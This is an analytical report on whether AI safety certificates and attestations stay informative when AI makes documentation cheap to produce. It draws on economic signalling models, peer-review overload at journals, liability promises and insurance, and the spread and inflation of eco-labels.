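Vaccari presents no data, and the hopeful result about competition depends on stronger applicants needing less effort to edit AI output. This assumption is doubtful for safety documents, because in the experiment by Marino and colleagues, a cheap model wrote plausible compliance documents for systems that did not exist. An unsafe developer might therefore not need to edit any more than a safe one.

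### Promises to pay

If documents no longer distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones, a developer could pledge money instead. *Three Ceilings* (2026) argues that when anyone can produce a persuasive document for almost nothing, the commitments that remain informative are those that cost something only on failure, such as an indemnity or damages agreed in advance. The reason, according to *The Institutional Window* (2026), is that the expected cost of such a promise doesn't depend on the cost of producing the document.

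In the certificate example, suppose each applicant must also promise to pay 500 if its system fails badly. If 2% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones fail this way, the promise costs a safe developer 10 on average and an unsafe one 150. With paperwork at 2 and fabrication at 5, the safe developer still gains 78 by applying, while the unsafe one would lose 57. The unsafe developer therefore has no financial reason to apply, even though fabricating the evidence is as cheap as before.

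The promise works only if buyers can prove that the system failed and if the developer can afford to pay. If buyers could prove only half of the failures, the promise would cost the unsafe developer 75 on average, and the developer would gain 18 by applying. If buyers could prove every failure but the developer had only 200 to pay them, it would gain 33 by applying.

Failures may become harder to prove as AI does more of the checking. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models a verifier that relies on the same underlying AI model as whoever produced the work. The two share some errors, so fewer failures can be proved. *Three Ceilings* accepts that this weakens the signal without destroying it, as long as the two don't share all their errors.

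Another obstacle is that courts in some countries will not enforce a promised payment far larger than the actual loss. By the reasoning in *Three Ceilings*, the law therefore limits promises on small contracts, and the provider's capital limits them on large ones. According to *The Institutional Window*, a promise that separates good providers from bad in a German software contract may be void in a British one.

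Insurance might get around the shortage of capital, but it can also remove the signal. Suppose that 60% of applicants are safe and that an insurer covers the full 500 without knowing which ones. It must charge everyone 66 to break even. The safe developer then gains 22 by applying and the unsafe one gains 27, so everyone applies, and the promise no longer costs the unsafe developer more than the safe one.

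Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, works this out for professional firms that use AI and may or may not have kept staff who can catch its errors. A given promise separates good firms from bad ones only on contracts within a certain range of values. The greatest width this range can have is proportional to

$$W + (1+\lambda)\,q\,K$$

where $W$ is the firm's own capital, $K$ is the insurer's, $\lambda$ is the insurer's mark-up, and $q$ is the probability that the insurer's audit reveals which kind of firm it is insuring. If the insurer doesn't look, $q$ is zero and its capital adds nothing to the width. A firm that passes on 90% of its losses can promise ten times as much, but it feels only a tenth of each promised dollar, so the two effects cancel out. In Bauer's illustration, with $W$ at 1.2, $K$ at 1.8 and a mark-up of 25%, the expression equals 1.2 without an audit and 3.45 with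 a perfect one. These values are not estimates of any real market.

The model shows only that promises can separate firms. In one of Bauer's examples, a market where nobody offers a promise is also stable. Bauer works at a compliance firm, which may have a commercial interest in the idea.

For AI safety, the amount of capital is probably the hardest constraint. Bauer reports that insurers began offering AI liability cover with eight-figure limits in 2025 and 2026, while some general liability policies began excluding generative AI in January 2026. Tens of millions of dollars might cover the losses from a chatbot's bad advice, but not those from a catastrophe. Cover that comes with a certificate, as with AIUC-1, gives a buyer more information than the certificate alone only if the insurer has examined the system or left the developer to bear some of the loss.

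### How far AI safety attestations resemble cover letters

Employers read job applicants' letters directly, but an attestation may need approval from a certifier, who can ask to see the system and refuse to sign. The studies of Freelancer.com are therefore most relevant to self-declarations and to certificates whose certifiers read only what the applicant sends them.

They also show that paperwork can be informative even when it takes little effort to produce. Having to spend ninety seconds on a letter did not stop anyone from applying for a job, but employers still learned something from the letters because good workers wrote better ones. Safety documentation may have worked in a similar way. A developer that had tested its system could copy out the results, while one that had not would have had to invent them convincingly. It is hard to say how much more effort that took, but a model that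 can invent convincing results removes most of the difference.

Buyers of AI systems may also take longer than employers to notice that an attestation is worthless. In Spence's model, employers learn how productive people are after hiring them and adjust what they believe about education. Employers on Freelancer.com usually know within days whether they have a working website. The buyer of an AI system may wait years for a rare but serious failure, and until then a worthless attestation could look as good as a sound one. Visitors to sites with the TRUSTe seal had much the same problem.

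For AI systems, track records are a less complete substitute than they are for freelancers. A new model has no history, and a few months without incident are weak evidence about rare failures. But developers do have histories. Spence leaves reputation out of his model because most people apply for jobs too seldom to build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas a large AI company repeatedly publishes claims about its models and has a reputation to lose. Relying on that reputation would favour established companies over new ones, a risk that Cui and colleagues also see for freelancers.

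In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers as a group gained by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for less able workers. A company that buys a less safe AI system might likewise pay less for it, but the discount would not help other people the system harms.

The closest thing in AI safety to Vaccari's supervised work trial is a test that someone other than the developer runs on the system itself. Software can make such a test cheaper to run, but better writing will not help the system pass if the developer cannot choose the questions or edit the answers.

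## Attestations that inform because someone checks

When a certifier tests systems itself, its attestations can be informative even if unsafe developers are as eager to apply as safe ones, because unsafe developers fail more often. Easier paperwork can still make attestations less reliable, either by changing who applies or by leaving the certifier too little time for each application.

### Dilution and overload

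Suppose a market has 100 safe developers and 300 unsafe ones, and a certifier passes 90% of safe applicants and 10% of unsafe ones. When applying is laborious, only 80 safe developers and 20 unsafe ones apply. The certifier passes 72 of the safe ones and 2 of the unsafe ones, so 97% of certificates go to safe developers. Then software makes applying easy, and all 400 developers apply. The certifier is as accurate as before, but it now passes 90 safe developers and 30 unsafe ones. This dilution lowers the share of certificates that go to safe developers to 75%.

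With four times as many applications, the certifier may also have to hurry. If that raises the false-pass rate to 30%, 90 safe developers and 90 unsafe ones pass, and a certified system is as likely to be unsafe as safe.

| | Applicants, safe / unsafe | Pass rates, safe / unsafe | Safe if certified | Safe if uncertified | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying is laborious | 80 / 20 | 90% / 10% | 97% | 9% | 0.43 bits |
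| Applying is easy | 100 / 300 | 90% / 10% | 75% | 4% | 0.41 bits |
| Applying is easy and the certifier is overloaded | 100 / 300 | 90% / 30% | 50% | 5% | 0.21 bits |

In this example, dilution alone hardly reduces the average information, because more safe developers now hold a certificate and the lack of one is stronger evidence that a system is unsafe. But dilution matters a lot to a buyer who used to accept certified systems without further checks. That buyer could compensate with a second inspection. If it were as accurate as the certifier's and its errors were independent, 96% of the systems that passed both would be safe. Overload is worse than dilution because it halves the information.

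When applying costs less, more unsafe developers apply because a small chance of passing becomes worth taking. If a certificate is worth 100 and applying costs 30, a developer with a 10% chance of passing would lose 20 on average. If applying costs 2, the same developer would gain 8 on average.

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, apply the same reasoning to scientific journals, where authors submit papers, experts check them, and publication serves as the certificate. In their model, when submissions rise, editors must turn to less suitable reviewers or ask more of the good ones, so reviews become less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit them, which adds to the overload. In the example above, overload would raise an unsafe developer's average gain from 8 to 28.

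Journals are especially vulnerable to overload because most don't pay their reviewers and so can't attract more by raising pay. A certifier that charges for each application can hire more assessors as applications increase, as long as enough skilled people exist. Overload is therefore probably a smaller danger for commercial certifiers than for journals, but dilution threatens both.

### A journal that kept checking

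In *More Versus Better*, published in the management journal *Organization Science*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 of the journal's submissions and 10,389 reviews from 2021 onwards, using detection software to estimate how much of each text AI had written. After ChatGPT appeared, submissions rose by 42%, and papers with substantial AI writing accounted for nearly all of the increase.

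The journal's editors rejected 69.6% of the papers with the most AI writing without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7% of those with little or none. They invited 3.2% of the AI-heavy papers to be revised and resubmitted, compared with 11.9% of the papers with little or no AI writing. The editors probably weren't reacting to AI itself, because AI use no longer clearly predicted rejection when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors. Heavy users of AI may have been weaker authors.

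To keep up, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, but some deputy editors still handled more than 250 papers a year. Reviewers also began to use AI, and over 30% of recent reviews contain some AI writing. Reviews with more AI writing focused more on a paper's theory and less on its data. Gartenberg and colleagues found little sign that this affected decisions, perhaps because editors discounted such reviews. A safety assessor who used AI the same way might examine a developer's reasoning and neglect its test results.

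The journal therefore seems to have avoided overload, at considerable cost. But nobody independently measured the quality of the submissions, so its true-pass and false-pass rates are unknown.

### Rewarding polish

Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model how a certifier affects the work people submit. Authors divide their effort between substance, meaning what a paper establishes, and presentation. The model compares a journal, where people judge papers, with a platform that only runs automatic technical checks. The journal gets more substantive work out of authors only if its reviewers don't reward presentation too much. If substance is all that counts, the condition is

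$$\frac{\text{reviewers' weight on presentation}}{\text{reviewers' weight on substance}} < \frac{\kappa}{\rho}$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost of presentation and $\rho$ measures how strongly presentation and substance compete for an author's time. Cheaper presentation lowers the threshold. Reviewers who are mildly impressed by good writing do little harm when good writing is expensive, because authors can't easily produce more of it. Once it is cheap, the same reviewers draw effort away from substance.

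In one of their numerical examples, $\rho$ is 0.01 and $\kappa$ is 0.005. The threshold is then 0.5, reviewers give presentation 0.28 times the weight of substance, and authors do about 6% more substantive work for the journal than for the platform. Lowering $\kappa$ to 0.004 reduces the threshold to 0.4 but raises presentation's relative weight to 0.46, and authors do about 2% less substantive work for the journal than for the platform. Bichler and Gopal note that such a reversal requires presentation to take far less effort than substance. That condition may be plausible for safety documents that a model can write in minutes.

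In the model, more capable authors produce more of both substance and polish, so reviewers who can't judge substance perfectly do better by taking polish into account. They may give polish more weight as it becomes easier to produce, because this can widen the gap in presentation between strong and weak authors, making polish a better clue. But the more reviewers rely on polish, the more effort authors put into it. A journal could stop this by committing to ignore presentation, for example with a form that asks reviewers to state a paper's contribution and evidence before they recommend anything. In one numerical example, reducing the difficulty of polish from 2 to 0.3 raises the gain in substantive work from this commitment about a hundredfold, from 0.003 to 0.31 per unit of an author's capability.

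By committing to ignore polish, reviewers lose a useful clue, though this matters less if they read carefully. But if worthless submissions are common and more polished than genuine ones, reviewers may do better to count polish against a paper than to ignore it. Fabricated safety documents might be such a case, though a rule against polish would also penalise honest developers who write well.

The argument about effort also weakens if AI makes polish effortless. Presentation then takes no time away from substance ($\rho$ is zero), so making polish easier no longer reduces substantive work. The main worry for AI safety would then be developers who skip the safety work altogether.

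Bichler and Gopal also analysed 150,634 reviews from ICLR, a large AI conference whose reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately. In 2024 and 2025, a higher presentation score went with a higher overall rating, even among reviewers of the same paper. The link was 37–41% as strong as the one for contribution. This doesn't prove polish swayed anyone, because a reviewer who likes a paper may raise every score, and clear writing makes evidence easier to judge. Between the two years, the relative weight of presentation rose slightly in the ratings but fell in the acceptance decisions, so it is unclear whether reviewers now give polish more weight.

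### How credibility can collapse

Good authors want a journal's endorsement only if readers respect it, and readers respect it only if most endorsed papers are good. Bichler and Gopal show how this can lead to a sudden collapse. Worthless papers lengthen the wait for a decision, and when reviewers endorse some of them by mistake, endorsements become less credible. Some good authors then leave, which lowers credibility further and leads more of them to leave.

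In their numerical illustration, reviewers accept worthless papers as readily as good ones. When the number of worthless papers is 10% of the number that good authors could submit, 97% of good authors submit. At 40%, 73% still do. At about 68%, only 29% do, and a slight further increase drives all of them away. Reducing the worthless papers to 40% again would not bring them back, because no author gains by returning alone, and about 6.5% of the good authors would have to return together.

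A flood of bad submissions doesn't always end this way. If worthless papers levelled off below 20%, the journal in the illustration would keep more than half of its good authors. If reviewers never endorsed a worthless paper, the flood would cause delays but no loss of credibility.

The model also assumes that the journal can't add reviewers during the surge, whereas *Organization Science* roughly doubled its senior editors. It treats good authors and producers of worthless papers as separate groups, and it assumes that AI reduces the effort of execution and writing but not of finding and interpreting an original idea. Bichler and Gopal present the collapse as a possibility and don't document an actual case.

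They suggest that the model also fits app stores and online marketplaces:

| | Journal | App store | Marketplace badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | What the paper establishes | How well the app works | Quality of the product or service |
| Presentation | Writing | Screenshots and descriptions | Photos and descriptions |
| Automatic checks | Code and consistency | Security and policy scans | Identity and transactions |
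| Human endorsement | Judgement of significance | Featured placement | Verified quality badge |
| Faulty submissions | Fabricated or mistaken results | Malware | Counterfeits |
| Valid but worthless submissions | Insignificant papers | Clones of other apps | Generic generated listings |

They have no data on the app stores or badges. For an AI safety attestation, the substance would be the safety work and the presentation would be the documentation. A true report of tests that were too easy might be the closest equivalent to a valid but insignificant paper. Software could confirm that the developer ran the tests and got those results, but someone would still have to judge whether the tests mattered.

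Safe developers may also be less free to leave than authors are. If a regulator or insurer requires the certificate, safe developers must keep applying for it even after buyers stop trusting it. A requirement could therefore prevent the collapse, though it would also attract unsafe developers.

### What certifiers gain from vagueness and leniency

A certifier may have aims other than telling good applicants from bad ones, especially if applicants pay it. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that, under certain conditions, a profit-seeking certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. It can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

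Suppose systems are worth between 0 and 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and buyers assume that an uncertified system is worth nothing. A certifier that passes everyone can charge nearly 50. Every developer pays, because a certified system sells for the average value of 50 and an uncertified one sells for nothing. Buyers learn nothing about which systems are better, and the certifier takes almost all the money.

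Many real certifiers also publish only a pass or fail. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) mentions that Underwriters Laboratory, an American product-safety certifier, typically keeps exact test results confidential. Certifiers may do this for reasons other than profit. The paper argues that a simple label can inform the public better than exact grades by persuading more companies to take part.

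Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But competition lets applicants choose who judges them. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006), someone with an idea or product to promote chooses its certifier. An earlier version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, describes certifiers as differing in how much they sympathise with the applicant and how much they care about quality for users. An applicant would prefer the most sympathetic certifier whose approval still persuades people. This limits how lenient a useful certifier can be if buyers know which certifiers are lenient, but if buyers can't tell, nothing stops applicants from choosing the most lenient one.

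When applications are cheap, developers can also benefit from shopping around, even if all certifiers are equally strict. Suppose five certifiers each pass 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, and make independent mistakes. A developer that submits an unsafe system to all five has a 41% chance of obtaining at least one certificate. A developer with a safe system is almost certain to get one, so the likelihood ratio favoring safety, given at least one certificate, is about 2.4, compared with 9 if each developer applies to only one certifier.

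Applying to one certifier after another works best for a developer when its failures stay secret. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) identifies conditions under which sellers first try a demanding certifier that doesn't disclose applications, then turn to a less demanding one if it rejects them. It also considers certifiers that give faster but less accurate answers, and whether a regulator should require transparency. If certifiers had to publish failed applications, a buyer could see that a developer had failed four times before it passed.

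Papers that *Organization Science* rejected give a faint sign of such shopping. Among those with the most AI writing, Gartenberg and colleagues found 1.9% in other journals, none of them selective, compared with 0.8% of those with little or no AI writing. But the 1.9% is only about eight papers, and the researchers couldn't trace most of the rejected papers.

### Keeping unsafe applicants away

Certifiers can respond by making unsuccessful applications more expensive. If a certificate is worth 100, applying costs 2, and an unsafe developer has a 10% chance of passing, a fee of 10 for every applicant would turn the unsafe developer's average gain of 8 into a loss of 2. But it would also drive away a small, safe developer that valued the certificate at only 12. Charging the fee only to applicants that fail would be better. The unsafe developer would still lose 1 on average, while the safe one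 would gain about 8 because it would rarely have to pay the fee.

How well the fee and the penalty deter an unsafe developer depends on the quality of the check. If overload raised that developer's chance of passing to 30%, the developer would gain 18 despite the fee, or 21 despite the penalty.

Journals are already trying such measures. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, reports that *California Management Review* introduced a submission fee in September 2026 because its limits on submissions had not been enough. From January 2027, a public administration journal will allow each author three submissions a year and no more than two rejections without review. This penalizes failure, since authors who waste their chances cannot try again.

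A submission fee at one journal may only shift the demand for reviewers to other journals. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) found that 113 of 500 economics journals charge a fee, including 68% of the top 50 but only 2% of the bottom 50. Rejected papers move down the ranking, so a fee reduces the total demand for reviewers only if authors give up sooner or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports. Similarly, a strict certifier's fee might send unsafe developers to a lenient competitor.

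A quota makes applicants choose which work to submit. In October 2026, the preprint site arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, after monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years to 40,363. Lawford argues that a quota makes use of what authors know about their own work. It requires them only to rank their papers, and at one computer science conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors are worse at estimating their chances of success. At another computer science conference, they typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, when about 25% were accepted.

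In Lawford's model, a fee works better than a quota when it affects all authors alike, because authors with several good papers can submit them all. A quota can work better when some authors find the fee much harder to pay than others. If each author has ten papers of similar average quality and may submit two, the quota works better once authors' sensitivity to the fee varies by more than about 15% of its average.

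A quota for safety attestations would mainly help with developers that have many systems, since they would have to choose which to submit. It would not stop a developer with a single unsafe system from applying.

Automated screening can make applications harder to fake. A certifier might require code and test logs and use software to rerun the tests. In the example above, an unsafe developer would stop applying once inventing a consistent set of records cost more than 8, even if its chance of passing stayed at 10%. Bichler and Gopal point out that better screening catches some bad submissions and discourages others. But AI can also make the records cheaper to invent, so the certifier would do better to run its tests on the system itself.

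Screening only documents could fail badly. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which referees working only from the text of research papers flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected versions. A corrected draft was only 1.2 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. A certifier that automated such reviews could keep up with any number of applications, but passing would be almost no evidence of safety.

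## Eco-labels: how they multiplied and what happened to their credibility

Applicants can shop around for a lenient certifier only if there are several, and few markets have as many as environmental labelling. An eco-label is an attestation, usually a logo on the package, that a product does less harm to the environment than others of its kind. Shoppers can't see how a forest was managed or what a factory released into a river, so they have to rely on the label.

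Eco-labels can become less useful in two ways. In label proliferation, competing labels multiply until buyers lose track of which ones are strict. Label inflation happens within one label, when so many products reach the top grade that it no longer helps buyers choose.

### From one label to more than 400

Germany created the first national eco-label, the Blue Angel, in 1978. An independent jury drawn from several interest groups awards it, according to Mayer Brown's *Ecolabels representative examples* (2021). MIT Sloan Management Review's *Choosing the Right Eco-Label for Your Product* reports about a dozen labelling programmes worldwide in the 1990s and more than 435 about two decades later.

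The later figure comes from the Ecolabel Index, an online directory used by most writers on the subject. *Have ecolabels had their day?* (2012), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, reported 431 labels there in April 2012. Price (2020), in *Ecolabel Index*, gave 457 in May 2020. The directory grew by only 6% in those eight years, and nearly all of its growth came before 2012.

These counts are rough. A directory lists only the labels its editors know about, so some of the early growth may be older labels that the editors found late. The number of countries in the index also fell from 246 to 199 between the two dates, which suggests that the editors changed how they counted.

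### Why so many people started labels

Anyone with a standard, a logo and some companies willing to use them could start an eco-label without permission. The World Resources Institute's *New Website and Survey Look Behind-the-Scenes at Ecolabels' Environmental Claims* (2010) described eco-certification as a "self-regulated" industry. A manager at the pump maker Grundfos told IMD that parts of the market looked like an industry of "selling stickers".

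Demand for labels also came from Walmart, Dell, the US government and other large purchasers, which had adopted green buying policies and needed proof that products met them, according to World Resources Institute's *2010 Global Ecolabel Monitor* (2010). The number of labels also grew because countries and regions had their own. A manager at Tata Steel complained to IMD that most labels in construction were national or regional and so acted as trade barriers for global companies.

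Other labels filled gaps left by governments. Fischer and Lyon's *Competing Environmental Labels* describes how Greenpeace, the World Wildlife Fund and other campaigners founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to sign a forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit. Trade law also makes it hard for a government to regulate how foreign producers make their goods, but a private label can set conditions for producers anywhere.

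A year later the American timber industry's association launched a rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which gave companies more flexibility. Environmental groups called it a sham, including in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement in 2005. Even so, by 2012 the industry's label and others under the same international umbrella organization had certified 232 million hectares of forest, compared with the FSC's 143 million.

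Such rivals are hard to prevent. Few companies can meet a strict label's standard, so the rest would like an easier label. An easy label achieves little, which gives campaigners a reason to start a stricter one.

### A model of two competing labels

Fischer and Lyon work out what happens when an industry label enters a market that already has a campaigners' label. Each company can reduce its environmental damage by an amount $s$, at a cost of $\theta$ per unit, and $\theta$ differs from company to company. Buyers will pay a price $p(s)$ that rises with $s$, but they can see only the label. A company therefore adopts a label with standard $s$ if

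$$p(s) - \theta s > p(0)$$

which the companies with the lowest costs will do. The campaigners choose the standard that produces the largest total improvement, meaning the standard multiplied by the share of companies that meet it. The industry association chooses the one that produces the largest total profit.

In the worked example, $p(s) = \ln(1+s)$ and costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. The last column follows from their figures.

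| Labels on the market | Standard | Price premium | Share of companies | Average improvement across the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' only | 9 | 2.30 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry's only | 2.16 | 1.15 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both (campaigners' / industry's) | 9 / 1.53 | 2.30 / 0.93 | 8.4% / 42.3% | 1.40 |

The industry label is looser when it competes with a strict label than when it is alone, because companies that can improve cheaply have already chosen the strict label and the rest would profit from an easier standard. The strict label then loses nearly half its members, who now do better under the industry label. In this example, the improvement from companies that previously had no label exactly offsets the improvement lost from those that switched.

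That balance depends on costs being evenly spread. When Fischer and Lyon simulated other patterns of costs and prices, the industry always loosened its standard and made more profit, and the strict label always lost share, in one case falling from 80% of companies to 20%. Whenever the campaigners responded by loosening their own standard, the environment did worse than under their label alone. Competition was more likely to help when the two labels appealed to different groups of companies.

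The buyers in this model know exactly what each label requires, so a second label gives them more information. In the example, when only the strict label exists, seeing whether a product carries it gives buyers 0.62 bits of information about how much its maker has improved, compared with 1.33 bits when there are two labels. A weak rival label can therefore harm the environment without making labels less informative.

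Labels begin to lose informational value when buyers can't tell them apart. If the companies in the example behaved as before, a product with either label would represent an average improvement of 2.8, compared with 9 previously. But their behavior would change, because a company gains nothing from meeting the strict standard if buyers pay the same for the easy one. Fischer and Lyon mention other research in which uncertainty about standards makes competing labels undermine one another, partly through the Groucho effect, where a label loses credibility because a doubtful product earned it.

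They did not test any of this on data. They conclude that the outcome depends heavily on how much costs vary within an industry, which nobody has measured across enough labels.

### What the European Commission found

People who argue that green labelling has failed usually quote figures from the European Commission's *Green claims*. It reports that 53% of green claims in the EU are vague, misleading or unfounded, and 40% have no supporting evidence. The EU has 230 sustainability labels and 100 green energy labels, and half of all green labels have weak or no verification.

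The first two figures come from a study the Commission published in 2020, which assessed 150 claims about a wide range of products. Even if the claims had been drawn at random, a sample of that size would leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Both figures cover claims of every kind, including manufacturers' own slogans, and only the figure on verification is specifically about labels.

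A second investigation, the European Commission's *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021), is often confused with the first. National consumer authorities looked through websites selling clothes, cosmetics, household equipment and other goods, and picked out 344 claims that seemed dubious. In 42% of these, they had reason to believe the claim was false or deceptive. In 59%, the trader offered no easily accessible evidence, and 37% used vague words such as "conscious" or "eco-friendly".

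The percentages in the press release describe only claims that had already aroused suspicion, although its headline was "half of green claims lack evidence". If a third of all claims had looked dubious, for instance, 42% of those would be 14% of all claims, not counting any bad claims the authorities had missed.

Neither investigation tested whether labeled products were greener than unlabeled ones, so neither measured the labels' informational value. A label with weak verification might still be informative if only greener companies applied for it, though TRUSTe's experience is a reason to doubt this. Each investigation also describes a single period, so neither can show that labels used to be more reliable.

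Three out of four products on the EU market carry a green claim, according to *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from the European Environmental Bureau, a campaign network. When green claims are this common, a shopper learns very little from seeing one.

### How the EU energy label inflated

The EU energy label also had problems, even though it had no competitors. It is compulsory for many household appliances and has graded them by measured energy use since the 1990s, originally from A to G. Manufacturers determine the grade themselves, but authorities can check it by measuring the appliance.

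As fridges improved, more and more of them qualified for class A. The EU added A+ and A++ for fridges in 2003 rather than moving the thresholds, and a 2010 directive made room for A+++. Meanwhile, minimum efficiency rules were removing the worst models from the market. From July 2012, most types of new fridge had to reach at least A+, so a grade that sounded better than excellent was now the legal minimum for those types.

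As with American cars and their crash-test stars, the products really had improved, and someone comparing a new fridge with a twenty-year-old one could still learn something from an A+. But the grades had become inflated for shoppers trying to find the new fridge that used the least electricity. A grade can supply up to 2.8 bits of information if products are spread evenly over seven grades, but at most 0.9 if 80% are in one grade and 10% in each of two others.

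The plus signs seem to have made matters worse. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012) had German consumers choose between hypothetical televisions with different prices and energy grades. Energy efficiency influenced their choices less when the scale had plus signs added above A than when it ran from A to G. One plausible explanation is that the difference between A+++ and A+ looks less important than the difference between A and C. The consumers were answering a questionnaire, and they might have looked harder if they had been spending their own money.

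A 2017 EU regulation brought back the A to G scale. The new labels reached shops in March 2021 for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, and in September for lamps. A fridge rated A+++ on the old scale could be rated C on the new one with no change in its electricity use. The EU set the thresholds so that few or no products would qualify for class A at first, which gave manufacturers something to aim for.

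The regulation also requires the Commission to review a label, with a view to rescaling it, when it estimates that 30% of the units sold are in class A, or that half are in A and B, if further technical progress can be expected. Manufacturers therefore know that a product in the top class may later be moved down. They may not welcome this, but without rescaling the top classes would probably become crowded again.

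Rescaling would do nothing about proliferation. A shopper who faces six different coffee labels needs to know which are strict, and still wouldn't know if one of them became stricter.

### Did strong labels lose credibility too?

By 2012, professionals were worried about eco-labels. IMD surveyed more than a thousand managers and sustainability specialists in 70 countries, and 92% rated consumer confusion, the fragmentation of labels and the lack of agreed criteria as medium to extreme challenges. Respondents also doubted the rigour of certification, and some thought labels were awarded suspiciously quickly, often within a year of the application. But these opinions were collected once, from people who dealt with labels at work, and don't show what shoppers believed.

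Some individual companies abandoned labels. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Ecover, a Belgian maker of cleaning products, boycotted the EU Ecolabel in 2009, saying that its lax standards let in inferior products. If Ecover was right, this was the kind of exit that can undermine a label's credibility, because a good applicant left rather than share the label with worse ones. Tesco, the British supermarket chain, dropped the Carbon Trust's label in 2012 because it cost too much and few customers recognised it.

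The EU Ecolabel survived Ecover's departure. The number of products carrying it more than quadrupled in 12 years to almost 90,000, according to Sustain Europe's *Happy World Ecolabel Day and 30 years of the EU Ecolabel* (2022). The European Circular Economy Stakeholder Platform's *EU Ecolabel* (2025) reports that it had passed 102,000 by April 2025. So companies still think the label is worth having, but this is only weak evidence of its credibility, because a label that became easier to get would also gain products.

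Sales are somewhat better evidence, since they depend on buyers. American retail sales of organic food rose from $3.8 billion in 1997 to $29.2 billion in 2011, while labels were multiplying. Organic food usually costs more, and shoppers can't taste whether a carrot is organic, so many people must have kept trusting claims that it was. Nearly four out of five American households also recognised Energy Star, the government's energy-efficiency label.

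We can't tell from these figures what would have happened with fewer labels. Organic sales might have grown faster, and people may buy organic food because they trust a particular shop or brand rather than the label. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that weak labels destroyed trust in all the strong ones. It seems more likely that shoppers kept relying on a few labels they knew and mostly ignored the other four hundred.

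Even a label that keeps its reputation can become less informative as more companies adopt it. Managers told IMD that a label sets a company apart only for a while. Once most competitors have it, it becomes the minimum needed to do business, and buyers learn more from its absence than from its presence.

### The EU restricts weak labels

Since 27 September 2026, EU law has banned unverified sustainability labels. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains the rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. A company may display a label only if a public authority established it or if it belongs to a certification scheme that publishes its requirements and is open to every company able to comply. An independent third party, legally separate from both the scheme's owner and the company using the label, must monitor compliance. Labels already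 on the market got no transition period.

The rules also restrict what a company can say without a label. It can't call a product "green" or "eco-friendly" unless it explains the claim clearly in the same place or can demonstrate recognised excellent performance. "Climate-friendly packaging" on its own is a generic claim, while a specific one such as "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" is lawful if it is true and not misleading. A company can prove excellent performance with the EU Ecolabel, the Blue Angel or a similar official label, or, for claims about energy, with top performance under the energy label.

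These conditions make it harder to obtain a label without being checked, but they don't require strict standards. Each scheme still sets its own requirements after consulting experts and other interested parties, and a company may own the scheme whose label it displays. An easy standard is still legal if compliance is honestly verified. The law therefore weakens the argument's premise that certifiers don't check, but does much less to help buyers tell strict labels from lax ones.

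In March 2023 the Commission proposed a companion directive that would have gone further. It told companies how to prove environmental claims, required an independent, accredited verifier to check them, and set new rules for running labelling schemes. The European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims* reports that on 20 June 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and that the final round of negotiations, due three days later, was cancelled. According to *The EU Green Claims Directive*, by the law firm CMS, Italy had withdrawn its support, which left enough governments opposed to block the law. The Commission's president then said that the Commission had never meant to withdraw the proposal, which was still listed as pending in October 2025.

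In its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November 2026, the European Commission proposes to withdraw initiatives that failed to win enough support. Bonini (2026), in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, counts 18 of them, and WKÖ (2026), the Austrian chamber of commerce, confirms that the green-claims directive is among them.

WKÖ welcomed the decision. Some claims would have needed an analysis of the product's whole life cycle, which takes a lot of data, time and money, and companies would have had to pay for the verifier and wait for the result before publishing anything. WKÖ predicted that they would have stopped making claims or withdrawn products from sale. Some of the lost claims would presumably have been ones that nobody could prove, which the law was meant to remove. But small companies with good products and little money would have stopped making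 claims too.

Gros (2026) writes in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies can no longer make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove that a claim is well founded.

### How far AI attestations resemble eco-labels

Many of the conditions that made eco-labels multiply also exist in AI safety. Buyers can't see the quality they care about, private bodies can write standards where governments have not, and an industry that finds one standard too strict can sponsor another. Fischer and Lyon's model suggests that an industry standard for AI would become looser once a stricter rival existed.

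The number of eco-labels had almost levelled off ten years before ChatGPT appeared, so cheap software did not cause their growth. Founding a label had always been cheap, and so had obtaining one where nobody verified anything. Compliance automation mainly lowers the cost of applying to existing certifiers, so its first effect is more likely to be dilution or inflation within a scheme than a flood of new schemes. The flood could still follow, since a language model can draft a standard for a new certifier as easily as a policy for an applicant. Software might also have the opposite effect. If it had made life-cycle analysis and verification much cheaper, WKÖ's main objection to the green-claims directive would have been much weaker.

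Another difference is that an insurer or hospital choosing an AI system can read the criteria behind a certificate and ask for the test results, while a shopper gives a detergent only a few seconds. That should make the proliferation of certificates less harmful, though the World Resources Institute found that eco-labels often confused professional purchasers too. Businesses buying AI also can't count on a law like the new EU one, which covers only what companies tell consumers unless a member state extends it.

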